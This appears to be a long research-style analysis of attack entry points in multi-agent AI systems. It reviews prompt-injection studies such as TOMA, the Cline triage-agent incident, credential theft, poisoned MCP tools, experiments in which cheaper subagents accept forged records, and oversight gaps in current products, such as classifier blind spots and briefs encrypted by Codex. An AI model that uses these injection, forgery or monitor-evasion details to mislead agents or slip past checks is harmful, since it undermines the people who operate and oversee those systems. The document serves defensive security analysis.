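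In TOMA, an attack designed by Liang and colleagues, the attacker first questions the system through its public interface and infers its layout from the answers, meaning which agents exist and which ones pass work to which. The attacker then plants text that looks to each agent like a normal part of the job. Liang and colleagues tested the attack in 180 configurations, combining three software frameworks, five layouts, three models, two kinds of task and two goals, and running each one 50 times.

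The outward-facing agent passed on the attacker's instruction in 56 to 94 percent of runs, depending on the configuration, and the powerful agent carried it out in 40 to 78 percent. The averages across configurations were about 76 and 58 percent, so roughly three out of four successful entries led to the final action. These rates are all higher than the invented figure of 30 percent for the support desk.

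These rates are probably too high for a current system, for two reasons. The experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all long superseded, and the attack depended on knowing the system's layout. When Liang and colleagues removed that knowledge and spread the planted text as widely as possible, the success rate for harmful commands fell below 10% in nearly every configuration. A customer who can only file a ticket can't learn the layout by questioning the support desk's orchestrator and reading its answers. However, if the company bought its support desk as a standard product, an attacker could buy the same product and practise on it.

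Liang and colleagues also tried TOMA on two popular open-source applications, one for research and one for financial trading, and it succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. In two of the three failures, the planted text ended up in a saved file that no agent read again. In the third, the exposed agent received mostly prices and technical indicators, which left little room for text that could steer an agent. An agent can therefore take in a lot of outside data with little exposure to attack if the data is nearly all numbers.

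Liang and colleagues showed that an agent with no dangerous tools of its own can be a sufficient entry point. They did not compare outward-facing agents with any other way in, because TOMA's attacker can plant text only in outside material. The 56 to 94 percent is therefore not evidence that attackers prefer outward-facing agents.

### The Cline incident

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. On 17 February 2026, an unauthorized person published a new version of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding agent with several million installations. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the weakness to an agent that the company had set up in December 2025 to sort GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could also run shell commands, a setup the company now regards as "functionally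 equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The agent could read the code and write on issues, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated process that built Cline's nightly releases, and that process held the credentials for publishing. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly build to run. In the model's terms, the agent could do little harm with its own permissions, but the harm possible through the connected build process was very high.

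The security researcher Adnan Khan, who writes as adnanthekhan (2026), found the weakness. In *Clinejection*, he says he reported it to Cline on 1 January, followed up several times without an answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within half an hour, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. Eight days later somebody used that token to publish the unauthorised version, which was available for about eight hours. The only change was an instruction to install a second program, which was harmless.

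The weakness and the misuse of the token are well documented, but the link between them is an inference, because nobody has publicly established whether the intruder came in through the sorting agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the agent the most obvious route, but says that the first step is unclear. In *AI agents as attack pivots*, the security consultant Schneider (2026) thinks it very likely that the attacker followed the whole route Khan had described, but notes that Cline's security advisory doesn't confirm it.

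Even so, the incident is the best real example of the first premise. The agent's job was to read what strangers wrote. It also ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. When Khan tested it in a copy of the project, it followed the planted instruction every time. An attacker evidently doesn't need to find an agent that runs on a cheap model.

The incident fits the rest of the claim less well. The sorting agent did not report to an orchestrator or any other agent. A shared cache connected it to the release process. Schneider describes agents like this one as bridges between places where anybody can write and systems that few people should be able to access. That description applies equally to subagents and to agents that work alone.

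### The orchestrator as the way in

The orchestrator is arguably the likelier entry point, because it takes part in every task, while a subagent sees only some of them. It reads the user's request and every report, and it can call on all the other agents, so an attacker who can choose would prefer it. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes small tests in which an attacker could address the orchestrator. The orchestrator often passed the attacker's request to the subagent that held sensitive information, and that subagent sometimes leaked the information despite instructions to protect it.

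Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared ways into a single system, which makes their study unusually relevant here. Their system had an orchestrator and five specialist agents, and it analysed financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, 50 times each:

| Route | Success rate |
|---|---|
| User's input to the orchestrator | 19% |
| Documents, data feeds and tool descriptions | 43% |
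| Messages between agents | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the others | 28% |

Paul and Nandy call the orchestrator the most vulnerable agent because it is a target in eight of the 14 attacks, though their table lists nine. Five of those nine come through other agents or build on a compromise elsewhere, so they are lateral movement towards the orchestrator. Three more require the attacker to be the user. The ninth is a poisoned tool description, which also works against the agent that runs code. If the attacker is an outsider and the users are honest, the orchestrator is mostly vulnerable only after the attacker has got in elsewhere.

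The gap between 19 and 43 percent also suggests that the subagents are the likelier entry points, since the specialist agents read most of the outside material. It needs to be read with caution, however, because Paul and Nandy used models from 2024 and reported the highest rate among three of them. The attacks differed in wording as well as route, so better wording may explain some of the gap. The experimenters also delivered every attack themselves, so the rates measure susceptibility but not exposure.

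The orchestrator can also become the entry point when a subagent resists a planted instruction but quotes it in its report. In the support-desk example, the ticket reader resists 90 of the 100 hostile tickets. If it copies the hostile passage into its report in 40 of those cases, and the orchestrator obeys 10 percent of the time, the orchestrator is the first agent compromised in four cases, compared with two for the mail agent. A ticket reader that reported only fixed fields, such as an order number and a type of complaint, would be much less likely to pass on such instructions.

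How likely an agent is to be an entry point depends largely on whether it reads outside content, such as web pages. Subagents are exposed when an orchestrator sends them to search the web and receives short summaries back. But if the orchestrator opens web pages itself and delegates only the tidying up, it is the exposed agent, and the claim that subagents are the likeliest entry points is wrong for that system.

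### Stolen credentials

Most tools require a credential, and agents' credentials are often badly protected, so an attacker may be able to steal one instead of deceiving an agent. Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Anyone who copies such a key can use it until somebody revokes it. Only 8.5 percent used OAuth, the system of delegated tokens that Drift used. A separate survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

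An attacker could collect working keys by reading files that people had published by mistake. This looks more practical than prompt injection, which has caused real harm in only two known cases in almost two years. It would also be familiar to ordinary intruders. SecurityWeek reports that stolen credentials were the first way in for 16 percent of intrusions in Mandiant's cloud investigations. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures.

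For a company that wants to protect its customer records, this is a serious objection to worrying about subagents first. An intruder with the records agent's key can change the records without going through the agent. The attacker never compromises an agent, so the intrusion has no entry point in the agent system and doesn't show which agent is likeliest to be compromised first. Still, attacks on agents may be a small part of the danger to whatever the agents can reach.

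The two methods can also be stages of one attack. If the usual reconstruction of the Cline incident is right, the intruder used an agent to steal a credential, then did the visible damage with the credential alone.

### Poisoned packages and tool servers

The last alternative entry point is the tool itself. Developers download tools and software packages that other people wrote, and an attacker can publish a malicious one or corrupt one that is already popular. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a study that found 47 malicious MCP servers on public registries. Some stole credentials, some ran the attacker's code, and others silently altered the results they returned. *aiAuthZ* (2026) gives two more examples, both from a secondary source. The package postmark-mcp went through 15 clean releases before its publisher added code that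 stole email. People downloaded corrupted copies of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, about 47,000 times in the three hours the copies were available.

Current models seem much worse at handling hostile tools than hostile text. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of their incidents offline, some in more than one version, and ran five models from 2026 through them. The models caused harm in 49 to 73 percent of runs with a malicious or altered component, compared with 0 to 28 percent of runs with injected text. All five models did worse with the malicious or altered components, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused no harm in its 138 runs with injected text.

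The difference makes sense because a model can learn to be suspicious of instructions on a web page, but when its user has asked it to install a tool, following the tool's instructions is part of the task. In some of the reconstructions, the model had almost nothing to be suspicious of. One mail server secretly added a recipient to every email the agent sent, so even a properly written email was leaked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such results measure the tool more than the model. The 49 to 73 percent therefore overstates how easily the models were fooled.

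A hostile ticket affects one task, but a hostile tool update affects every task that uses the tool until somebody notices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mail agent's sending tool turns malicious and stays in use for 500 tasks, and that half of them go wrong. That makes 250 compromised tasks, compared with 10 from tickets. Nobody knows how often this happens to a typical company, because we don't know how many agents used the 47 servers or the 47,000 downloads. For a company that installs many tools from strangers but receives few messages from them, poisoned tools could easily be a more likely entry point than hostile messages.

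Poisoned tools are only partly an alternative to subagents as the likeliest entry point, because the attack enters through whichever agent has the poisoned tool, and at the support desk the subagents have the tools. The attack can even begin at an agent that never reads text from outsiders. Closer supervision of the agent would not necessarily catch it, since the agent's log might contain only ordinary emails to the right customers. The company would have to check the tool and keep checking it, because anyone who examined postmark-mcp during its first 15 releases would have had good reason to approve it.

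## Whether cheaper subagents are easier to mislead

Developers often run subagents on cheaper models, so a subagent may be more susceptible to attack than its orchestrator, as well as more exposed. The difference in susceptibility seems to depend on the kind of attack. In an experiment on two commercial products, cheaper subagents were much worse than their orchestrators at recognising forged records. However, tests of planted instructions show no consistent relationship between a model's susceptibility and its price or size.

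### An experiment with forged records

Wang and Mannby used 180 short passages of fiction, each recording a fact that no model could know from its training, such as who designed a certain treaty. Each passage also named a wrong candidate, so a model had to understand the text to choose correctly. They asked an agent which candidate was right. The genuine record was always in the store of files with the forgeries, so a careful agent could still find the answer.

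Each forgery had two flaws. Its date was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record carried. The forgeries took several forms:

- A correction was a notice that someone had amended the earlier record.
- A gloss was a note, signed by a senior archivist, claiming that people had misread the record.
- Repetition meant several later sources that gave the same false reading.
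- A stack combined all of these, as five documents in a store of 35 files.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator ran on Claude Opus 5. In some runs it searched the store itself. In others, the experimenters removed its file tools, so it had to send a subagent running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, an orchestrator on GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra, a lower-cost model from the same family. Codex has no setting that removes the orchestrator's file tools, so the experimenters told the orchestrator to delegate and checked each run. They also wrote a reference program of about 200 lines, which they could inspect and change throughout.

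A model made an error if it answered correctly without the forgery but gave the attacker's answer with it. The table gives the number of errors in 180 runs.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Cheaper model alone | With cheaper subagent | With equal subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, stack | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | not run | 128 | not run |
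| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, stack | 99 | not run | 122 | not run |
| Codex, correction | 172 | not run | 180 | not run |
| Codex, repetition | 0 | not run | 0 | not run |

Opus 5 made one error when it read the stack itself, 75 when Haiku 4.5 read it, and none when a second copy of Opus 5 read it. The reference program showed the same pattern over repeated runs. There were no errors in 540 runs when the orchestrator read alone, 11 in 540 with an equally strong subagent, and 553 in 900 with a weaker one.

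Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. That fits the gloss, where each product did almost as badly as its cheaper model did alone. It fits the stack less well, because Claude Code made 75 errors while Haiku 4.5 alone made 136. Opus 5 may have rejected some of Haiku's false reports, or Haiku may have done better because it usually had to summarize the store for the orchestrator, whereas on its own it had to choose between two names.

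The whole system and the cheaper model mostly failed on different questions. With the gloss in Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 alone got 22 facts wrong and the whole system got 20 wrong, but only five of those facts were the same. Some of this difference is due to chance, since two runs of the same test disagreed 13 percent of the time. A company therefore can't make a cheap model safe to use as a reader by finding the cases it gets wrong and sending only those to a better model.

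### How far the result reaches

Delegation alone did not cause the errors. When the store contained no forgery, delegating to the cheaper subagent produced no errors in 180 runs in either product, and the runs with equal subagents had almost none. The wording of the brief is harder to rule out as a cause. Neither product let Wang and Mannby rewrite the brief, so they could give the subagent exactly the same question as the orchestrator only in their reference program. An equal subagent handled an improvised brief well, but a vague brief might cause more errors in a weaker model.

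The cheaper model is sometimes also older. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes a fast model suited to running several copies in parallel, which makes it a natural choice for subagents. But it came out in October 2025, nine months before Opus 5, so age may explain some of the gap between them. Codex gives a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released Sol and Terra together. The reference program's comparison is the least realistic, because three of its five weak pairings used GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini, which few companies would choose today. Even so, the most resistant weak pairing, GPT-5.5 with GPT-5-nano, made 92 errors in 180.

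The experimenters forced the orchestrator to delegate, so the 75 errors show how bad the outcome is when it relies on the cheaper subagent. The experiment didn't test how often the orchestrator would rely on the subagent if it could also open the files, in which case it might check a surprising claim itself.

Strong readers also failed. Wang and Mannby report two errors in 1,080 runs for orchestrators that read the store themselves, but that total covers only four combinations of system and forgery, and the orchestrator did nearly perfectly in all of them. It leaves out the 172 times Sol accepted a correction and the 31 times Opus 5 did. When Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws from the correction, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 runs and Sol in all 180. This is hardly a fault in the models, since nothing in the file gave the forgery away and a better reader helps only when there is something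 to notice.

The effect carried over to other kinds of documents. In small tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, the orchestrator made no errors in 59 runs when it read the documents itself and 32 errors in 60 runs when it delegated the reading. The effect did not appear with a code repository, where one search was enough to check a claim. A subagent that reads refund policies or customer complaints may therefore be a better target for forgeries than one that reads code.

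### What a summary leaves out

Claude Code passes on the subagent's messages in human-readable form, so Wang and Mannby could read what the orchestrator received. When Opus 5 opened the forged stack itself, its output mentioned the missing provenance (the record of where a document came from) in all 180 runs, while Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96.

The orchestrator gave the wrong answer after 54 of the 84 reports that omitted the warning, or 64 percent, and after 21 of the 96 that included it, or 22 percent. So the omission seems to cause many of the errors. But a report with the warning was still a poor substitute for the record, since Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in only one of 180 runs when it read the record directly.

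A summary of the support desk's false refund approval would drop the warning sign in the same way. "A manager approved the refund" reads like a good summary, but it omits the only reason to doubt the claim, which is that it came from the person who wants the money.

These figures don't prove that the omission caused the errors, because nobody assigned warnings to reports at random. Haiku may have mentioned the problem mostly in easier cases. With the gloss, Haiku's reports mentioned provenance in 55 of 180 runs. The error rate was 7 percent with the warning and 13 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

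Wang and Mannby suggest another explanation, that delegating removes the occasion to check. Opus 5 took an average of 6.3 turns with tools when it read the stack itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because delegation changes both how much the orchestrator does and what it sees. They could test it by requiring or forbidding one look at the original record while keeping everything else the same, but they have not run that experiment.

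Models were also more likely to accept a forged report when it arrived as the result of a subagent's work (102 of 120 runs) than when the same words arrived as a message from a fellow agent (18 of 39). An orchestrator apparently gives a subagent's report some of the trust it gives to a tool.

Evidence from outside this experiment suggests the same behavior. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had another Claude model compare the draft safety assessment with the company's internal records. The review cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to study settings with subagents in future. It did not publish how often this happens, so the finding supports the direction of the experiment's result but not the size of the effect.

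### When the orchestrator sees only the report

Wang and Mannby simulated a chain of three agents to study how a false claim passes between agents. An attacker argued with a worker, the worker wrote a report, and an aggregator used that report to give the final answer, without seeing the argument or the original source. They tried five models as the aggregator, including Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

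The aggregators made no errors in 780 runs with an honest worker, but they were wrong 95 to 98 percent of the time when the worker was under attack. Once the worker had been fooled, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. The aggregator had one report and nothing to compare it with, so repeating it was sensible rather than gullible. The experiment shows that a strong model can't recover evidence it never received. It provides little evidence of how a strong model would treat a doubtful report if it could look further.

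Supplying the source to the aggregators brought their errors down to 0 in 780, although the workers were still just as often fooled. Wang and Mannby then tried several remedies in a real product, with 40 runs each:

| Remedy | Errors in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The subagent must quote the original record | 3 |
| A checker hears only that the store may be unreliable | 1 |
| The orchestrator reads the record itself | 0 |

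The samples are too small to rank the remedies, but each made a large difference. Having the orchestrator read the record gives up much of the saving from delegation. Warning the agents to be suspicious costs almost nothing, and its success is a little surprising because it adds no evidence. The warning probably works by making the agents look for flaws, in which case it would do little against a flawless forgery. A standing warning could also make an orchestrator reject genuine corrections, which would be a nuisance in a business that corrects its records every day.

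If the ticket reader has to quote the sentence that mentions the approval and say who wrote it, the records agent can check the quote and see that the "approval" is a customer's claim.

### Are cheaper models easier to take over?

None of this shows that cheaper subagents are easier to take over, because Wang and Mannby succeeded only with forgeries, never with explicit instructions. Most of the evidence on takeovers comes from independent benchmarks and from system cards, the reports developers publish on their tests of a new model.

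Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, has a widely used test that draws on the public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, in which people wrote injections against leading models. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on this test for all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, Terra and Luna, the cheapest. The cheaper the model, the more likely an attacker is to succeed within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a different test, in which the attacks come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find injections. In the results TechRepublic gives from that test for instructions hidden in outside content, the cheaper models are harder to mislead.

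| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | GPT-Red, per attempt | Forged gloss, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% | 0 of 180 |
| Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% | 58 of 180 |
| Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% | not tested |

The two injection tests don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to strengthen the defences of the three GPT-5.6 models, so they may have learned to resist that attacker about equally well. Gray Swan's attacks came from people with a wider range of ideas. Against the older GPT-5.1, however, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. In another OpenAI test, on search and function calls, Terra scored 0.946, Sol 0.910 and Luna 0.897, where 1 means complete resistance.

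Terra was slightly harder than Sol to take over in two of OpenAI's tests, yet it accepted 58 forged glosses while Sol accepted none. Terra is the most informative model in the table because a developer who looked only at OpenAI's injection scores would have no reason to expect this difference.

Claude models also change places from one test to another. On the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5, at 5.9 percent against 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic compares the models in three settings, using attacks that researchers had refined on earlier Claude models. These are success rates per attempt, with the models' extended reasoning switched on and without the extra filters that its products use:

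| Setting | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.3% | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Browsing | 0.28% | 2.09% | 2.64% |
| Operating a computer's screen | 2.25% | 0.18% | 0.07% |

The cheapest of the three resisted attacks best in coding and browsing and worst in computer use. Fable's coding figure mostly reflects the older Claude Opus 4.8. A filter can send requests that look like cybersecurity risks to that model, which answered 95 percent of Fable's requests in this test. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable answered itself. A stronger attacker succeeded in 57 percent of attempts on Fable, always through Opus 4.8, and failed in all 2,826 requests that Fable handled itself.

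The filter also sent 57 percent of Opus 5's coding requests to the fallback but none of Sonnet's, so some of Sonnet's lead in coding may come from the fallback. The fallback can't explain everything, because Sonnet 5 already did better in browsing in July, before these tests included fallbacks, at 0.93 percent against 3.70.

A company that assigns a strong model to its ticket reader should therefore check which model actually reads the tickets. In practice, this is the same problem as delegating to a cheaper subagent, except that the switch happens inside one product and the company may not have chosen it.

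### What independent tests add

Independent tests are just as mixed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that injections took over GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of runs but the much smaller GPT-5-nano in only 8.4 percent. Haiku 4.5, the model that forgeries misled so often, had the same rate as GPT-5-nano. But small models also had the two highest rates, with GPT-4o-mini at 33.8 percent and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 41.9 percent.

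Haiku's low rate came with a drop in its success at its assigned tasks, from 75.0 to 52.6 percent under attack. An agent that stops working is safer than one that follows an attacker's instructions, but stopping it might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a support desk.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 5,200 runs with injections in web pages. The injections succeeded 4.2 percent of the time against small models, 1.2 percent against large ones and 0.6 percent against both medium-sized and closed-source ones. The page's format made more difference than the model's size. Attacks worked much better when software had flattened the page into plain text, which removes the layout that helps a stronger model tell parts of the page apart. With raw web pages, some models seemed resistant only because they failed before producing anything usable.

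The effect of size is easier to isolate in older open models. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested several sizes of Qwen 2.5. The success rate was 47.0 percent for the version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 42.5 percent for the one with 14 billion. The rate for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was 27.1 percent, so the developer's training probably mattered more than doubling the size.

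In *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters obeyed every injection, while one with 8 billion resisted blunt commands to ignore its instructions. But the smaller model obeyed every time when the same kind of command came in a different format. *RIPA* notes that its models differ in family, training and provider as well as size, so its results show that size doesn't guarantee resistance but can't rule out an effect of size.

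That problem affects most of these comparisons, because a cheap model is usually smaller than its expensive counterpart but may also be older or have had different safety training. The generation can matter a good deal. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is significantly more robust to injection than Sol. A new cheap model could well resist injection better than last year's flagship.

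### Model strength and the structure of the system

Some researchers think the way a system is arranged matters more than how strong its models are. Liang and colleagues' finding that dividing the work defeated two older attacks lends some support to this view. So does another experiment by Wang and Mannby, in which another agent, presented as an expert, contradicted a model's correct answer. When the models couldn't see the source, Haiku 4.5 gave in on 168 of 180 questions, GPT-5.5 on 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on none. When they could see it, 12 of the 13 models, including the cheaper Haiku 4.5, never gave in, even when the supposed expert cited evidence. Only GPT-3.5-turbo still did.

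Stronger models can even be easier to mislead. In a simulated test of 18 models, Wang and Mannby let each model answer correctly, then presented either a forged document or a bare claim from another agent. Sonnet 5 and Sol accepted the forged document every time and Opus 5 did so 91 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for Haiku 4.5. Those three stronger models never accepted the bare claim, while Haiku did in 28 percent of cases. This is probably because strong models change their answers when the evidence changes, as they should unless the evidence is forged. In the file store, Opus 5 did well because it could compare the forgery with the genuine record.

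So "easier to mislead" covers more than one trait. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's worst-case tendency to yield to false claims tracks its size. But *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found no steady improvement with size when users pressed models to abandon the evidence in front of them. Two small Gemma models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, scored zero when the user appealed to authority.

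Wang and Mannby kept the layout of the products fixed and replaced the reader, so they can show that a weaker reader raises the error rate in that layout. They cite a 2025 study by Arora and colleagues that compared five layouts and different ways of sharing context without varying the strength of the agent that reads the evidence. A company could use such a study to rank layouts, but not to learn whether a better reader would have helped more. Comparing the sizes of the two effects wouldn't settle much either, because each depends on how drastic a change the experimenters made. Replacing Opus 5 with Haiku 4.5 is a big change, and so is hiding the source.

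The results fit together fairly well if the system's structure determines which agent has to judge the hostile text, and that agent's strength affects how well it does so. If so, upgrading the orchestrator does little when a cheap subagent still reads the tickets and reports only its conclusion. Upgrading the subagent helps directly, and so does including the relevant part of the ticket in its report.

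The choice of model probably matters more to where attackers get in when they use false claims than when they plant instructions. In the invented support-desk figures, the mail agent becomes the likelier entry point only if it is more than five times as susceptible as the ticket reader. On Gray Swan's test, Luna was about twice as easy to take over as Sol, which would not be enough to change which agent is the likelier entry point. With the forged gloss, Haiku 4.5 made 22 errors and Opus 5 made one. That ratio is very rough because it rests on Opus 5's single error, but a gap anywhere near that size could make a cheap mail agent the likelier entry point for false claims, even though the ticket reader sees far more of them.

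## How much oversight subagents receive

A subagent that accepts a forged record does less damage if somebody notices in time. The claim that subagents are the likeliest entry points assumes that people watch subagents less than orchestrators and so won't notice. This is only partly true of current products. Some check a subagent's actions more thoroughly than the orchestrator's, but show the user much less of what the subagent does.

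### Kinds of oversight

Oversight can happen before, during or after an agent's action. Approval requires a person or a reviewing program to agree to an action before the agent takes it. Automatic checks run while the agent works and can block a tool call or flag a suspicious page. Logs record what the agent did, and someone can later review the logs or the result. Only approval and automatic checks can stop an action, such as a refund, before it happens.

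A log is useful only if someone reads it. The chance that it reveals a wrong action is roughly:

share of actions recorded × share of records somebody reads × chance that the reader recognises the problem

Suppose the support desk records every tool call, and a manager reads 2 percent of the records and recognises half of the wrong actions in them. The manager then catches 1 percent of all wrong actions. More detailed records would help investigators after a theft, but they would hardly change that 1 percent unless they also made wrong actions easier to recognise.

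It also matters whether a check covers a subagent's report or its actions. A check on actions could catch the stray query in the data theft that Naik and colleagues describe, even if the database agent's report looked normal. It would not catch the misled ticket reader. To catch that, somebody would have to compare the ticket reader's report with the original ticket.

### Default settings

Vendors change their defaults often, so each entry in this table has a date. The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and *Choose a permission mode*. The last column covers a beta feature of OpenAI's programming interface (API), which companies use to build their own multi-agent products.

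| Default | Claude Code | Codex | OpenAI's multi-agent API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a subagent's tool calls | A second model on Pro, Max and Team plans; the user on Enterprise plans and API keys (Sept 2026) | The user (May 2026) | The developer decides (Nov 2026) |
| Whether a background subagent can ask a person | Yes, for permission (Nov 2026) | Yes, in interactive sessions (June 2026) | The developer decides (Nov 2026) |
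| What the user sees | The orchestrator's answer, and the subagent's transcript on request for a short time (Nov 2026) | One combined answer, and transcripts on request (Nov 2026) | The developer decides (Nov 2026) |
| Whether anything checks handoffs | A scan of every report (Nov 2026); in auto mode, also a review of the brief and the finished work (Sept 2026) | OpenAI's guide to subagents describes no check (June 2026) | OpenAI's servers carry the handoffs, so the developer's software can't hold them back (Nov 2026) |

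### Claude Code

On the cheaper plans, Claude Code starts in "auto mode", in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic says the classifier reads the brief before a subagent starts, applies the same rules to the subagent's actions as to the orchestrator's, and reviews the full history of actions when the subagent finishes. If that last review raises a concern, the orchestrator receives the subagent's report with a security warning at the top. The orchestrator's own work gets no final review, so in this mode subagents are subject to more automatic checks than the orchestrator is.

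These checks would still miss the false refund approval. The classifier doesn't review file reads, or edits to files in the working folder. If the support desk kept its tickets and notes as files in that folder, the ticket reader could do its whole job without triggering a check on any individual action. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of tool calls. This keeps hostile text in a ticket from reaching it directly, but also prevents it from comparing a report with the ticket. When the records agent credits the account, the classifier receives a manager's request to settle complaints and an action that seems to settle one. A separate scanner checks incoming tool results for suspicious content, but a customer's claim that a manager approved a refund may not look suspicious.

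Claude Code also scans each subagent's final report in every mode. According to Anthropic, the scan looks for patterns such as text that imitates Claude Code's system messages or mentions settings that switch off permission checks. It can add a warning or make the imitation harmless, but it doesn't determine whether the content is malicious. The report arrives under a header stating that any approval claimed inside it carries no authority from the user. That could make an orchestrator more careful about the refund, but the approval claimed in the ticket is from another manager, which the header doesn't rule out.

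Subagents in Claude Code normally run in the background while the user does something else. When one needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name on it. But the subagent can't ask the user an ordinary question, because Claude Code withholds the tool for doing so. A subagent that receives a forged correction can therefore request permission to run a command, but it can flag the correction as suspicious only in its report. If the user grants a permission for the rest of the session, it also applies outside the subagent, including in the main conversation, which may be more than the user intended.

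The user has little time to look at a subagent that finishes successfully. Its row disappears from the panel at once, though the user can still open its transcript from a task list for the next 30 seconds. Subagents can also start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. In an interactive terminal session, only the top subagent's summary comes back, so one short report may cover the work of many agents, each summarising what the one below it found.

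### Codex

Codex relies more on limiting what its agents can do without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs by default without network access and in a sandbox, a set of restrictions enforced by the operating system that typically confine it to the current project. In June 2026 OpenAI said that subagents inherit this sandbox. If a subagent needs to do something outside it, the user receives a request labelled with the subagent's thread and can open the thread before answering. If the session can't ask anyone, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error.

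Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, a commentator's guide from May 2026, names the user as the default approver, though users can hand approval decisions to an automatic reviewer. Subagents' work has since become easier to inspect. Blake Crosley's *Codex CLI Guide 2026* notes that a release on 20 November lets users open a subagent's transcript beside the main conversation without changing a setting.

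The orchestrator's briefs became harder to inspect that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that Codex had encrypted its instructions to subagents since early June, so the session history contained an unreadable string in place of the brief. The change affected GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not the smaller Luna, and OpenAI had given no reason for it. A developer asked OpenAI to save a readable copy on the user's machine. In late July, Daniel Vaughan's *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) still described a log with timestamps and events but no readable briefs. Codex has since moved to a newer default model, so this may have changed.

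A company with such a log could show that the orchestrator had delegated something at 10:42 and could perhaps see what the subagent did next. But it couldn't tell whether the subagent had exceeded its instructions or the orchestrator had asked for the wrong thing. After an attack, this would make it harder to identify which agent the attacker compromised first.

### Systems that companies build themselves

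With OpenAI's multi-agent API, oversight depends mostly on the developer. An agent can request a function the developer has defined, but the developer's own software has to run it. OpenAI confirms that this applies to agents at every level of the system. A company can therefore add a software gateway at that step to inspect each call and refuse those that break its rules.

The gateway would not cover everything, because OpenAI's servers start the subagents, deliver messages between them, and run some tools, including web search. A subagent could read a hostile page and pass on its contents without making any call that the gateway could refuse. OpenAI's sample programs also show the user only the top agent's answer. One of them writes the subagents' text to a separate log for the developer, but someone would have to choose to read it.

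Some enterprise platforms offer human approval as a setting. In ServiceNow's supervised mode, for example, a person must agree before an agent acts.

### How many companies watch their agents

There seems to be no good public figure for how many organisations review what their subagents do, and not just what their orchestrators do. A general survey question about whether companies monitor their agents would not supply one. A company that had never changed a setting in Claude Code could truthfully answer yes because the classifier monitors its agents, and so could a company that stores every log and reads none. It would be more useful to ask companies what share of subagent runs someone had examined in the past month, and what they had compared the subagents' reports with.

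The nearest available figure on subagent oversight comes from OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app inside the company came from sessions in which an automatic reviewer had replaced human approval. Other companies may behave quite differently, because OpenAI built that reviewer and employs people who study its mistakes.

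### Are subagents watched less than orchestrators?

People probably see less of what subagents do than of what the orchestrator does. Users read the orchestrator's answer because they asked for it, but they have to go looking for a subagent's transcript. Cai and colleagues add that agents can now create and end other agents while a system is running, with little human oversight of either step. Older security practice assumed that an administrator would set up each account before anyone used it.

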